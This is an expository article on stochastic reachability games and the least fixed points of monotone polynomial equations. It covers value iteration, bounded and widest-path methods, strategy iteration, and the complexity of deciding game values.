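# Polynomial fixed-point equations and the values of stochastic reachability games

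## Stochastic reachability games and the equation x = P(x)

In a stochastic reachability game, two opponents and chance move a token around a graph. One player, Max, wants the token to reach a target position, and the other, Min, wants to prevent this. Each position belongs to Max, Min or chance. A player chooses the next position when the token is on one of their own, and chance picks it at random with known probabilities. Usually neither player can be certain of winning, so the value of a position is defined as the best probability of reaching the target that Max can guarantee however Min plays.

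The values of neighbouring positions depend on one another. A position where chance sends the token left or right with equal odds is worth the average of the two positions it leads to, and a position where Max chooses is worth as much as the better of the two. Writing one such equation for each position gives a system, x = P(x), with one unknown per position. Systems of the same kind arise for populations that may die out and for recursive programs that may not halt. These systems often have more than one solution, and only one solution gives the values.

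### Origins

The oldest equation of this kind goes back to Francis Galton, who asked in the nineteenth century how likely a male line of descent is to die out. Suppose a man has 0, 1, 2, … sons with probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂, …, and each son has sons with the same probabilities. As Esparza, Kiefer and Luttenberger explain in *Solving Monotone Polynomial Equations*, the probability that the line dies out is the smallest non-negative solution of x = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + …. Mathematicians now call Galton's model a branching process, and later work extended it to populations with several types of individual. Biologists use it to model populations, and physicists have used it to model nuclear chain reactions.

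In 1953 Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, in which both players choose a move at the same time and the two choices together determine the probabilities for the next state. Shapley assumed that play stops with some positive probability at every step, which ensures that his equations have exactly one solution. A game about reaching a target need not stop, so uniqueness is not guaranteed. In *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992), Anne Condon studied simple stochastic games, in which the players take turns moving on a finite graph, and asked how hard it is to decide which player has the better chance of winning.

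Etessami and Yannakakis connected the two lines of research in a pair of conference papers from 2005 and 2006, which they later combined in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games*. They added players to Galton's branching processes and to a class of recursive programs, and showed that both lead to the same equations.

### Positions, strategies and value

A turn-based stochastic game has a finite or countably infinite set of positions, each belonging to Max, Min or chance. Finitely many arrows leave each position, and the arrows out of a chance position carry probabilities that add up to 1. One position is the target. Several targets can be merged into one, since the game ends once the token reaches any of them. Some authors use an equally expressive set-up without chance positions, in which a player picks an action that then determines a random draw.

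A general strategy for Max assigns a probability distribution over the available moves to each history of play that ends at one of Max's positions. A pure strategy never randomises, and a memoryless strategy depends only on the current position. A strategy that is both pure and memoryless therefore fixes one move for each of the player's positions. A finite game has finitely many such strategies, although their number grows exponentially with the number of positions.

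Once Max has settled on a strategy σ and Min on a strategy τ, only chance remains. Play from a starting position u is then an ordinary Markov chain, and there is a definite probability Pr(u, σ, τ) that the token ever reaches the target. The value of u is

value(u) = sup_σ inf_τ Pr(u, σ, τ) = inf_τ sup_σ Pr(u, σ, τ).

In the first expression, Max commits to a strategy and Min replies knowing it; in the second, Min commits first. Going second can only help, so the first number is at most the second. Their equality, known as determinacy, is a nontrivial theorem. Etessami and Yannakakis take it from a 1998 result by Donald Martin, which covers every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with countably many states and bounded payoffs.

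The definition uses a supremum rather than a maximum, and the difference matters for infinite games. Suppose that Max can raise a counter as many times as she likes. If she stops at n, she wins with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and if she never stops, she loses. The value is 1, but no strategy wins with probability 1. Etessami and Yannakakis give a small recursive program that behaves this way. In the infinite games that their programs generate, Min always has an optimal strategy that is pure and memoryless, while Max may have only strategies that come arbitrarily close to the value. In finite games, both players have optimal strategies that are pure and memoryless.

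### The local equations

Write x_u for the unknown value of position u. The target has x_u = 1, and a dead end that is not the target has x_u = 0. For every other position, think of what happens after one move. The token stands at some successor v, and from there the rest is a fresh game worth x_v. So

- at a Max position, x_u is the maximum of x_v over the successors v;
- at a Min position, x_u is the minimum of x_v over the successors v;
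- at a chance position, x_u = Σ p(u,v)·x_v, the average with the transition probabilities as weights.

Finite games need nothing more, but products appear when success requires two separate things to happen. If an individual has two children, its line dies out only if both children's lines die out. Since the children reproduce independently, the probability is x·x, or x_a·x_b if the children have different types a and b. Similarly, to terminate, a program that calls a procedure must return from the call and then finish the remaining work, so the two probabilities multiply.

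Etessami and Yannakakis proved that the product still gives the correct values when the game has players, provided that each procedure has a single point of return. This needs a proof because a player could let her moves in the second part depend on what happened in the first.

Esparza and colleagues give a small example that has every operation in it:

X = max{0.7Y + 0.3, 0.6XY + 0.4}
Y = min{X, 0.8Y² + 0.2}.

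There are two species, X and Y, and Max wants everything to die out. Max controls each X and has two options for it. Under the first, it becomes a Y with probability 0.7 and otherwise vanishes. Under the second, it becomes an X and a Y with probability 0.6 and otherwise vanishes. Min controls each Y and can either turn it into an X or let it split into two Ys with probability 0.8 and otherwise vanish. The equation x = P(x) for this game has two solutions with both unknowns between 0 and 1, namely (0.475, 0.25) and (1, 1).

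### Least and greatest fixed points

In all these systems P is continuous and monotone. Monotone means that raising some coordinates of x never lowers any coordinate of P(x), which holds because the coefficients are non-negative and max and min preserve order. When the unknowns are probabilities, P also maps the cube [0,1]ⁿ into itself. In what follows, x ≤ y means that x is at most y in every coordinate, and 0 and 1 also denote the all-zeros and all-ones vectors.

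Any monotone and continuous P from [0,1]ⁿ to itself has a least fixed point q* and a greatest fixed point g*. Applying P repeatedly converges to q* when starting from 0 and to g* when starting from 1.

The proof starts from 0 ≤ P(0), which holds because 0 is the smallest vector in the cube. Applying P to both sides repeatedly gives P(0) ≤ P²(0) and so on, so the sequence 0, P(0), P²(0), … never decreases in any coordinate. It also never exceeds 1, so it has a limit, q*. By continuity, P(q*) is the limit of P(Pᵏ(0)), which is the same sequence shifted by one place, so P(q*) = q*. If y is any other fixed point, then 0 ≤ y implies Pᵏ(0) ≤ Pᵏ(y) = y for every k, and hence q* ≤ y. The same argument, starting from 1 with the inequalities reversed, proves the statement about g*.

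This is a special case of a theorem usually named after Stephen Kleene. Alfred Tarski's version does not require continuity and obtains q* as the greatest lower bound of all vectors y with P(y) ≤ y. Without continuity, plain iteration may stop short of q* and have to continue through a transfinite sequence of steps, as Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo (2025) recall in *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration*. Tarski's description is also useful in practice. To prove that q* ≤ y, it is enough to check that P(y) ≤ y, which takes one application of P.

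One equation in one unknown is enough to show that the choice of fixed point matters. Take

x = 1/3 + (2/3)x².

The equation x = 1/3 + (2/3)x² describes an individual that leaves no children with probability 1/3 and two children with probability 2/3. Multiplying out gives 2x² − 3x + 1 = 0, or (2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0, with solutions 1/2 and 1, both of which are valid probabilities. Iteration from 0 produces 0, 0.333, 0.407, 0.444, 0.465, 0.477, ..., and it can never pass 1/2, because x ≤ 1/2 implies 1/3 + (2/3)x² ≤ 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The r-th number in this sequence, counting the initial 0 as number zero, is the probability that generation r is empty, which answers Galton's question about r generations. The probability that the line ever dies out is the limit, 1/2. Iteration from above starts at the other solution, 1, and stays there.

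An equation can have more than one solution even without products. A chance position whose only arrow leads back to itself has the equation x = x, which every number solves. The token never reaches the target from there, so the value is 0, again the least solution.

In a finite turn-based game, the least solution q* gives the value at each position. The iterate Pᵏ(0) contains the best probabilities that Max can guarantee of reaching the target within k − 1 moves, so the value is at least every iterate and therefore at least their limit q*. Conversely, if Min always moves to a successor where q* is smallest, then q* at the token's current position never rises on average, whatever Max does. Since q* is 1 at the target, the probability that the token has reached the target by any given time is at most q* at the starting position, so the value is also at most q*.

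Etessami and Yannakakis proved the corresponding theorem for equations with products, where the iterates have a slightly different meaning. After k + 1 rounds, the iterate is at least the value of the game stopped after k steps and at most the value of the game stopped after 2ᵏ steps. These bounds are far apart because each round evaluates both factors of a product, while the program runs them one after the other.

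In other cases, the greatest fixed point is the right one. If x_u is the probability of avoiding a target forever, the natural starting vector is 1, because the target has not yet appeared. Each iteration then excludes the ways the target could appear within one more step.

### Three questions about a value

It would be nice to ask simply for the value. In a finite game with rational probabilities this makes sense, because the value is a fraction whose numerator and denominator have a number of digits polynomial in the size of the game. Once products enter, the value can be irrational, and worse. Esparza and colleagues point out that the least solution of

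x = (1/6)x⁶ + (1/2)x⁵ + 1/3

has no expression in radicals at all. An algorithm cannot print such a number, so the literature asks for something else.

The qualitative problem is to decide whether the value is exactly 1, or exactly 0. The quantitative problem is to decide whether the value is at least a given rational number r. The approximation problem is to output a number within a given error ε of the value.

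A solution to the quantitative problem is the most useful of the three. Setting r = 1 answers the harder half of the qualitative problem, and repeatedly halving an interval gives an approximation, with one question per binary digit. An approximation may not solve the quantitative problem, because the value can be so close to r that no reasonable number of digits separates them. It may not solve the qualitative problem either. For example, the equation x = (1 − p) + px² has solutions 1 and (1 − p)/p. The least solution is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.9996 at p = 0.5001, so an approximation with an error of 0.001 cannot distinguish the two cases. In several of the models, however, one can decide whether a value is 1 from the structure of the system, without computing the value's digits, and the qualitative problem can then be far easier than the quantitative one.

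### Complexity classes and two problems about numbers

Complexity theory measures the time or memory an algorithm needs as a function of the length of its input in bits. Here the input is the list of equations, with each probability written as a fraction in binary.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, and coNP is the same with "no" in place of "yes". Whether P equals NP is still open. OpenAI released several hundred AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and Fortnow (2026) judged in *Open No More* that none of them brings us closer to an answer.

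A problem in NP ∩ coNP has certificates for both answers. The standard example is the quantitative problem for finite games, where a good strategy for Max certifies that the value is at least r and a good strategy for Min certifies that it is not. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October manuscripts, lists algorithms for stochastic games that run in quasipolynomial time, roughly n raised to a power of log n.

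TFNP is the class of search problems in which a solution always exists and a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed one. Finding a pair of optimal strategies in a finite game is in TFNP.

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains NP and coNP. PSPACE was long the standard upper bound for equations with products, through a reduction to the existential theory of the reals. This is the problem of deciding whether a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, and ∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to it in polynomial time. In the reduction, qᵢ* ≤ r holds exactly when there are real numbers x ≥ 0 with x = P(x) and xᵢ ≤ r. If any fixed point satisfies the last inequality, the least one does too, so the formula doesn't have to require that x be the least.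 Max and min can also be expressed, since y = max(a, b) means that y ≥ a, y ≥ b, and y equals a or b.

Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, a paper that ChatGPT wrote almost entirely, lowered the upper bound by proving that ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, a tower of classes inside PSPACE. The tower is built on PP, the class of problems that can be solved by deciding whether more than half of all possible guesses of polynomial length pass a polynomial-time test. At each higher level, the test can also use a subroutine that solves problems from the level below. Meiburg's proof places ∃ℝ in the fourth level, and a similar proof that OpenAI released a week after the date of his manuscript places it in the twenty-sixth. The quantitative problem for the equations above is therefore in the fourth level too.

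Two arithmetic problems are evidence that it will be hard to go much lower. SQRT-SUM asks, for given positive integers n₁, …, n_k and b, whether √n₁ + … + √n_k ≤ b. A pocket calculator is enough to check whether √2 + √3 ≤ 3, since the sum is about 3.146, but nobody knows how many digits suffice in general. Exact equality is easy to recognise, because it requires every nᵢ to be a perfect square. The hard case is when the sum is very close to b but not equal to it. Elder (2026), in *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility*, explains that computing polynomially many digits of each root would decide the question in polynomial time if every non-zero difference between the sum and b were at least 2 to the power −p(L), for some known polynomial p in the input length L. No such bound is known when the integers under the roots may vary. The problem has been open since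 1976, and *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026) notes that it is not even known to be in NP.

PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether the last number computed by a straight-line program is positive. Such a program starts from the number 1, and each line adds, subtracts or multiplies two earlier results. A short program can produce integers far too long to write out. Computing 1 + 1 = 2 and then squaring thirty times gives a number with more than a billion binary digits, and a program can subtract one such number from another. PosSLP is at least as hard as SQRT-SUM, because a polynomial-time algorithm could compare sums of square roots if each integer operation took one unit of time regardless of length, and a subroutine for PosSLP can replace the comparisons in that algorithm. Meiburg also improved the upper bound for both problems by showing that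 a randomised polynomial-time algorithm solves them if it can call a subroutine for PP.

SQRT-SUM and PosSLP both reduce to the quantitative problem for recursive programs with a single point of return, even when chance makes every choice. A polynomial-time algorithm for comparing such a least solution with a rational number would therefore also solve both problems in polynomial time.

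## Finite turn-based games: writing the equations and computing the least solution

A finite game with two decisions and one coin toss is enough to produce equations with infinitely many solutions.

### A game with infinitely many solutions

The token starts at s, which belongs to Max. She can move it to u, or to a position c where a fair coin sends it to the target or to a dead end. Position u belongs to Min, who can move the token back to s or on to the target. The coin is worth 1/2, so two equations remain:

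x_s = max(x_u, 1/2)
x_u = min(x_s, 1).

No unknown exceeds 1, so the second equation simplifies to x_u = x_s. The first then becomes x_s = max(x_s, 1/2), which holds whenever x_s ≥ 1/2. The solutions are therefore the pairs (a, a) with 1/2 ≤ a ≤ 1.

Both positions have value 1/2. Max can guarantee at least 1/2 by tossing the coin as soon as the token is at s. Min can prevent her from doing better by always moving from u back to s. Max can then reach the target only by tossing the coin, and if she never tosses it, the token moves between s and u forever and she loses.

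In the solution (1, 1), x_s is 1 because x_u is 1, and x_u is 1 because x_s is 1. Each equation relates a position's number only to the numbers of its successors, so the numbers on a cycle can be too high and still satisfy the equations, even though going around the cycle never reaches the target. The least solution has no such excess, because iteration from 0 counts only what Max can achieve in a fixed number of moves. The pair (x_s, x_u) goes from (0, 0) to (1/2, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) and stays there, while iteration from (1, 1) stays at (1, 1).

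The cycle between s and u is an end component, which is a set of positions together with some of their available moves, such that these moves can take the token from any position in the set to any other but never out of the set. Eisentraut, Kelmendi and colleagues (2022), in *Value iteration for simple stochastic games*, worked out when an end component gives the equations more than one solution. Their test compares the highest value Max can get by leaving from one of her own positions with the lowest value Min can concede by leaving from one of his. If Min's exit has a higher value than Max's, Min would rather stay, and every number between the two values gives rise to a solution. In the game above, Max's exit is the coin, worth 1/2, and Min's is the target, worth 1, so the solutions range exactly from 1/2 to 1.

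Cycles are harmless when both players want to leave them. Suppose u led to a position worth 1/4 instead of the target. Then x_u = min(x_s, 1/4), and since x_s is at least 1/2, the only solution is x_s = 1/2 and x_u = 1/4. Eisentraut and colleagues proved that without harmful end components, iteration from above converges to the value, provided it starts with 0 at the positions that have no path to the target.

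### Stopping games

Condon's early algorithms avoided the problem by assuming a stopping game, in which the token reaches the target or a dead end with probability 1 whatever the players do. The equations of a stopping game have exactly one solution.

To see why, suppose that the least solution x and the greatest solution y differ, and mark the positions where the gap y − x is largest. At a marked chance position, the average gap over the successors equals the maximum gap, so every successor is marked too. At a marked Max position, a move that is best according to y leaves y unchanged and cannot raise x, so the gap cannot shrink and the successor is marked. At a marked Min position, a move that is best according to x also leads to a marked successor, because it leaves x unchanged and cannot lower y. Players who follow these moves keep the token on marked positions forever. The target and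 the dead ends are unmarked because x and y agree there, so the token never reaches them and the game is not stopping. Phalakarn and colleagues call this kind of argument the maximality inheritance principle.

Condon also showed how to turn any finite game into a stopping one, by giving every move a small probability ε of sending the token to a dead end. If we do this to the moves at s and u, the equations become

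x_s = (1 − ε)·max(x_u, 1/2)
x_u = (1 − ε)·min(x_s, 1),

and the only solution is x_s = (1 − ε)/2, x_u = (1 − ε)²/2. When ε is small enough, rounding recovers the original values.

This construction adds on the order of n·r chance positions to a game with n Max positions and r chance positions, according to Auger, Badin de Montjoye and Strozecki (2021) in *A Generic Strategy Improvement Method for Simple Stochastic Games*. The extra positions slow down algorithms whose running time is exponential in the number of chance positions. Precision is a worse problem, because ε has to be smaller than 4 to the power −N in a game with N positions. Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games*, note that this is below the precision of double-precision arithmetic, about 10⁻¹⁶, once a game has 27 positions.

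Tiny probabilities also make iteration slow. In the converted game above, each round of iteration from 1 multiplies the numbers by 1 − ε, so they take about 0.7/ε rounds to reach 1/2. The game has five positions, so ε must be below 1/1024, and iteration takes more than 700 rounds, compared with two rounds for iteration from below on the original game.

Křetínský and colleagues measured the effect on quadratic programming, a method that encodes the game as one optimisation problem and originally required a stopping game. Condon's version, which also requires every random draw to be a fair coin flip, solved 3 of 34 test games within 15 minutes. A version without the fair-coin requirement, and with ε added only where necessary, solved 14. A version that uses extra constraints to describe the end components and needs no ε solved 19.

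### How slow value iteration can be

Value iteration from below needs no conversion, since it always converges to the least solution. The difficulty is knowing when to stop.

In a chain of chance positions numbered 1 to n, a fair coin moves the token one step forward on heads and back to position 1 on tails. Heads at position n leads to the target. A run of n heads takes the token to the target from any position, and such a run eventually occurs with probability 1, so every position has value 1.

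If the target is set to 1 at the start, the number at position 1 after k rounds of value iteration is the probability of a run within k tosses. The probability that a run ends at any given toss is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so this number is at most k/2ⁿ. Reaching even half the true value therefore takes at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. For n = 30, the number is still below 0.001 after a million rounds.

A common rule is to stop when no number changes by more than, say, 10⁻⁶ in a round. In this chain the largest change in round k is 2⁻ᵏ for every k up to n, because only the position exactly k heads away from the target changes. With n = 30, the rule ends the computation after 20 rounds, when the number for position 1 is still 0. A program could determine from the graph alone that the value is 1. But if the first toss instead picks one of two such chains, one leading to the target and the other to a dead end, the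 value is 1/2 and a program can no longer find it this way.

Errors of this size also occur in practice. In experiments by Křetínský and colleagues, value iteration with the usual stopping rule was off by more than 0.1 on three models. Their test set also includes hm_30, a chain with 61 positions and no decisions, which Haddad and Monmege designed as a hard case for value iteration. Ordinary value iteration stopped on it within a second, but without any guarantee of precision. The versions that guarantee precision all timed out after 15 minutes.

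### Bounds from both sides

Bounded value iteration keeps a lower bound L, which starts at 0, and an upper bound U, which starts at 1, and stops when they differ by no more than the desired error. The bounds are always valid, so a user can interrupt the computation and still know how large the error might be. The remaining problem is to stop U from getting stuck in end components.

If Max is the only player, she can move around an end component until she reaches the exit with the highest value. All its positions then have the same value, and an algorithm can merge them into one before it starts. This fails when Min also has positions in the component. Suppose that Min can move from p to q or r, and that from either of them Max can return to p or leave. Leaving is worth α from q and β from r. If α < β, Min moves to q, so p and q are worth α while r is worth β, and the algorithm may merge only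 p and q. If α > β, it may merge only p and r. An algorithm that approximates α and β may never determine which is larger, because they may be equal.

Eisentraut and colleagues therefore leave the graph alone and lower U directly, which they call deflating. Each round has three steps:

1. Apply the equations to both L and U.
2. At each Min position, keep only the moves that look best according to L, and find the largest end components in what is left.
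3. In each of these components, bring U down to Max's best exit, as measured by U, wherever U is higher than that.

The third step is safe because Min can always stay inside an end component. Max must then leave through one of her own exits or lose, so no position in the component has a higher value than her best exit. This is true of every end component, so the third step is safe even after a wrong guess in the second.

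In the game with s and u, moving to the target looks worse for Min than moving back to s, so the second step finds the component {s, u}. Max's only exit is the coin, so U drops to 1/2. Eisentraut and colleagues give a similar example where the exit is a draw with three equally likely results: the target, a dead end and another try. The bounds are 1/3 and 2/3, then 4/9 and 5/9, then 13/27 and 14/27, so the gap shrinks by a factor of three each round.

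The proof of convergence resembles the one for stopping games. If U stayed above the value in the limit, the positions with the largest gap would contain an end component where U is higher than Max's best exit, and another round would lower U there. This is a contradiction, assuming that another round leaves the limit of U unchanged. The 2018 conference version makes that assumption without proof, but it isn't obvious, because the components found in the second step can change as L improves, so the update is not continuous. The 2022 version proves that the update becomes continuous after finitely many rounds, once L is accurate enough to rule out Min's bad moves permanently.

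Computing the upper bound often adds negligible time. On a model with 400,000 positions, Křetínský and colleagues measured 10 seconds with or without it. But on a game with 20,003 positions, nearly all of them in one large end component, it increased the time from 161 seconds to 856. Deflating only every hundredth round reduced this to 226 seconds.

Phalakarn and colleagues found a way to compute U without looking for end components. They give each move a width, which is the average of the current U over the positions it can lead to. A path to the target is as wide as its narrowest move, and a path that never reaches the target has width 0. Max then chooses both his own moves and the results of the random draws to find a wide path, while Min tries to force a narrow one. The outcome of this game at each position is the new U.

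Two positions on a cycle can no longer keep each other's upper bounds too high, because only paths that reach the target count. In the game with s and u, Min always returns the token to s, so every path to the target goes through the coin. The coin move has width 1/2 as soon as U is 0 at the dead end, and one round later U is 1/2 at both s and u. A variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm solves the path game exactly, settling positions in order of decreasing width. An earlier widest-path method used the lower bound L to decide which of Min's moves to keep, so slow convergence of L also delayed U. The 2025 method computes U independently of L.

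The table gives some of the running times, in seconds, that Phalakarn and colleagues report for a precision of 10⁻⁶ and a time limit of 600 seconds. PET2 is a heavily optimised program based on deflating. Optimistic value iteration computes L, adds a small margin to get a candidate y, and uses Tarski's test P(y) ≤ y to check that y is a valid upper bound.

| Game | Deflating | PET2 | Optimistic | Widest path |
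|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid, 15 × 15 grid, "exit" | 185.4 | 28.0 | 191.6 | 32.2 |
| hallway human, 10 × 10 grid | 11.7 | 10.2 | 11.7 | over 600 |
| investors (2, 40) | 166.6 | 86.4 | 200.2 | 271.3 |
| cloud (7) | over 600 | over 600 | 19.2 | 8.1 |
| manyECs (10000) | over 600 | 108.6 | over 600 | 30.6 |
| ECchain (10000) | over 600 | over 600 | 64.7 | 22.7 |

The last two games are artificial and have very many end components, so the widest-path method should do well on them. Phalakarn and colleagues designed ECchain to make the lower bound converge slowly. The method also does best on cloud, which comes from a case study of IT systems, but it fails on a hallway game that the others solve in about ten seconds, so no method is best on every game.

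### From an approximation to the exact value

Suppose a game has r chance positions, and the probabilities at each one have a common denominator of at most q. Auger and colleagues proved that, once both players have fixed pure memoryless strategies, the values of all positions have a common denominator of at most qʳ. For fair coins this is 2ʳ, which improves on Condon's original bound of 4ʳ. The bound qʳ cannot be improved, because in a row of r chance positions where the token moves on with probability 1/q and otherwise falls into a dead end, the first position has value exactly 1/qʳ.

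Two different fractions with denominators of at most M differ by at least 1/M². So if an approximation has an error below 1/(2M²), with M = qʳ, only one such fraction lies within that error, and the continued-fraction algorithm finds it quickly. The game with s and u has one coin, so its value is 0, 1/2 or 1, and any error below 1/4 is small enough. In general the approximation needs only about 2r·log₂ q binary digits, but value iteration may take exponentially many rounds to produce them.

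Another approach is to use the approximation only to find the best moves. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators*, show that an error of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾D⁻ⁿ is small enough for this in a stopping game with n unknowns and denominators of at most D. Any two different values are far enough apart that an approximation this accurate ranks them correctly, so the moves that look best are best. Fixing these moves turns the equations into an ordinary linear system, whose solution gives the exact values.

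This shortcut can fail in a game that is not stopping. At s, moving to u and tossing the coin both have value 1/2. If Max always moves to u, the token circles forever and she gets 0, so she must break ties in a way that makes the token progress towards the target.

### Strategy iteration

Strategy iteration works with strategies and evaluates each one exactly. It goes as follows:

1. Choose a pure memoryless strategy σ for Max.
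2. Compute the probability v of reaching the target from each position when Max plays σ and Min replies as well as possible. Only Min has decisions left, so linear programming does this in polynomial time.
3. At each Max position, look for a successor with a higher v than the one σ chooses. Where there is one, switch to a successor with the highest v. Leave every other choice as it is.
4. If nothing has changed, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2 with the new strategy.

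Suppose Max starts in the game above by moving from s to u. Min replies by moving back, so v is 0 at both positions. The coin is worth more, 1/2, so Max switches to it. Now v is 1/2 at both positions and no successor of s is better than the coin, so the algorithm stops with the right answer.

Two facts make the method correct. The first is that a switch never lowers the value of a position. When Max plays the new strategy and Min plays his best reply to it, the old v never falls on average as the token moves, because the average stays the same at chance positions, no successor of a Min position has a lower v, and Max's new moves are at least as good as the old ones. In the long run the token reaches the target, where v is 1, reaches a dead end, where v is 0, or circles in some set of positions forever. Max cannot have switched anywhere in such a set, because the token would keep returning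 to the switch and each pass would raise the average of v. The old strategy therefore makes the same moves there, so Min could have trapped the token against it too, and v is 0. Hence the old v at the start is no larger than the probability of reaching the target under the new strategy. At a position where Max switched, the new value is strictly higher.

The method also cannot stop before v equals the value of the game. If no switch is available, v satisfies all the equations of the game, so v is at least the least solution, which is the value. Since σ guarantees v, v is also at most the value, so the two are equal. The algorithm terminates because Max has finitely many pure memoryless strategies and the algorithm never repeats one.

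Křetínský and colleagues start from a strategy that is certain to bring the token to the target or to a position of value 0, because a bad start might prevent convergence. Auger and colleagues proved that any starting strategy works if Max switches only for a strict gain. With an arbitrary start, the evaluation in step 2 must return the true probabilities. If Max moves from s to u and Min moves back, the local equations are just x_s = x_u, so a solver could return 1 for both and end the algorithm with the wrong answer. Only one player should switch at a time, because greedy switching by both at once can fail to converge.

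If Max has n positions with two moves each, she has 2ⁿ strategies, so strategy iteration takes at most 2ⁿ rounds. The best bound for a deterministic rule is only slightly lower, of the order of 2ⁿ/n. Auger and colleagues add a bound of n·qʳ, which holds because no value can exceed 1 and each time a value rises, it rises by at least q⁻ʳ. A game with 100 Max positions and ten fair coins (n = 100, q = 2, r = 10) therefore needs at most 102,400 rounds, whereas 2ⁿ/n is about 10²⁸. The new bound is still exponential in the number of coins, and strategy iteration does take exponential time on some games.

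### Linear equations with min and max

Chatterjee and colleagues asked how much of this depends on the coefficients being probabilities. In their systems, each unknown is the minimum of some other unknowns, the maximum of some others, or a linear expression whose coefficients may be negative or add up to more than 1. Choosing one option in every minimum and maximum leaves a linear system x = Qx + b. They call the equations halting if the powers of Q tend to zero for every such choice and every mixture of choices, and absolutely halting if this remains true after each coefficient in Q is replaced by its absolute value. Halting equations have exactly one solution, so it remains only to determine whether an algorithm finds it.

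| Equations | Strategy iteration | Value iteration | Simple strategy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting, no negative coefficients | converges | converges | converges |
| Absolutely halting | can cycle | converges | converges |
| Halting | can cycle | can cycle | converges |

Negative coefficients break strategy iteration. The proof that a switch never makes a strategy worse relies on monotonicity, but with a negative coefficient, raising one unknown can lower another. Chatterjee and colleagues give an absolutely halting system with three maxima in which strategy iteration returns to its initial strategy after six switches. In a halting system with two maxima, value iteration returns to its starting vector after six rounds.

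Simple strategy iteration changes one choice at a time. It finds the highest-numbered minimum or maximum whose equation fails and switches it to the next option. It always reaches the solution, but it may have to try every combination of options, even in stopping games with a single player. Randomising the order helps somewhat. With two options in each of n equations, the expected number of recursive calls is at most (3/2)ⁿ, compared with 2ⁿ combinations.

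The top row of the table includes what Chatterjee and colleagues call halting branching processes, whose coefficients are non-negative but may add up to more than 1. Suppose each X leaves two Ys, and each Y leaves on average 0.3 Xs and 0.1 successes. The expected numbers of successes satisfy x = 2y and y = 0.3x + 0.1, so x = 0.5 and y = 0.25. The coefficient 2 is not a probability, but substituting y = z/2 gives x = z and z = 0.6x + 0.2. These equations describe a token that moves from Y to X with probability 0.6, to the target with probability 0.2 and to a dead end otherwise. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that suitable weights always exist and that a linear program finds them, so these processes are equivalent to finite stochastic games. The equivalence concerns expected numbers, which add up. The equations for the probability that a population dies out contain products, which this rescaling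 does not remove.

The same paper improves the running-time bounds for stopping games. For fixed strategies, the probability that the token is still moving shrinks in the long run by a constant factor per move. Let γ be the largest such factor over all pairs of strategies. Value iteration then gets close enough to recover the exact values in O(n/(1 − γ) · log(2D)) rounds, and strategy iteration finishes in O(m/(1 − γ) · log(1/(1 − γ))) rounds, where m is the total number of options in the minima and maxima. Earlier bounds for value iteration used the probability that play has ended after n moves. In a row of n positions where the token stays put or moves on with equal probability, a token starting at the far end has only a 2⁻ⁿ probability of finishing within n moves, which makes the old bound exponential. The new bound is polynomial because γ is 1/2. In the chain where tails sends the token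 back to the start, 1 − γ is roughly 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, so the new bound is also exponential, which is unavoidable because value iteration needs exponentially many rounds on this chain.

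## Finite turn-based games: how hard it is to decide the value

Value iteration and strategy iteration always find the values of a finite game, but each takes exponential time on some games. To find out whether another method could always be fast, complexity theorists study the problem of deciding whether the value of a given position is at least 1/2. Condon showed in 1992 that this problem is in NP ∩ coNP, and nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for it until November 2026.

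Deciding whether a value p is at least r reduces to the case r = 1/2 by adding a new starting position that belongs to chance. If r is above 1/2, the token moves from the new position to the old start with probability 1/(2r) and otherwise to a dead end, so the new position has value p/(2r). If r is below 1/2, the token moves to the old start with probability 1/(2(1 − r)) and otherwise to the target. In both cases, the new position's value is at least 1/2 exactly when p ≥ r.

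### Certificates for both answers

Suppose that the value is at least 1/2. Max has an optimal strategy that is pure and memoryless, so it consists of one arrow for each of her positions, and this short list is the certificate. To check it, delete all her other arrows. Only Min and chance now have any influence, and it remains to compute how low Min can push the probability of reaching the target. This takes two steps:

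1. Find the set Z of positions from which Min can avoid the target with certainty. Start with the target alone and keep adding positions: a chance position once one of its arrows leads into the set, a Min position once all of its arrows do, and a Max position once its only remaining arrow does. Z consists of the dead ends and everything else that never joins the set.
2. Make the sum of all the unknowns x_u as large as possible, subject to x_u = 1 at the target, x_u = 0 on Z, x_u ≤ x_v for every arrow from a player's position u to v, and x_u ≤ Σ p(u,v)·x_v at every chance position u outside Z.

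The second step is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The true probabilities satisfy its constraints, and no other solution exceeds them. This is because if Min plays his best reply, x at the token's position never falls on average. The token ends up in Z or at the target with probability 1, since anywhere else it could stay forever would let Min avoid the target and so would belong to Z. Hence x at the start is at most the probability of reaching the target.

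The first step rules out the false solution x_s = x_u = 1 in the game with s and u from the previous section. If the proposed strategy for Max moves from s to u, the set starts with the target, gains the coin, and then stops growing, so s and u both belong to Z.

If the value is below 1/2, the certificate is an optimal strategy for Min. Fixing this strategy leaves only Max and chance, and this time the linear program needs no preprocessing. It minimizes the sum of the x_u subject to x ≥ 0, x_u = 1 at the target, x_u ≥ x_v for every arrow from a player's position, and x_u ≥ Σ p(u,v)·x_v at chance positions. These constraints mean that P(x) ≤ x, and by Tarski's theorem the smallest such x is the least fixed point.

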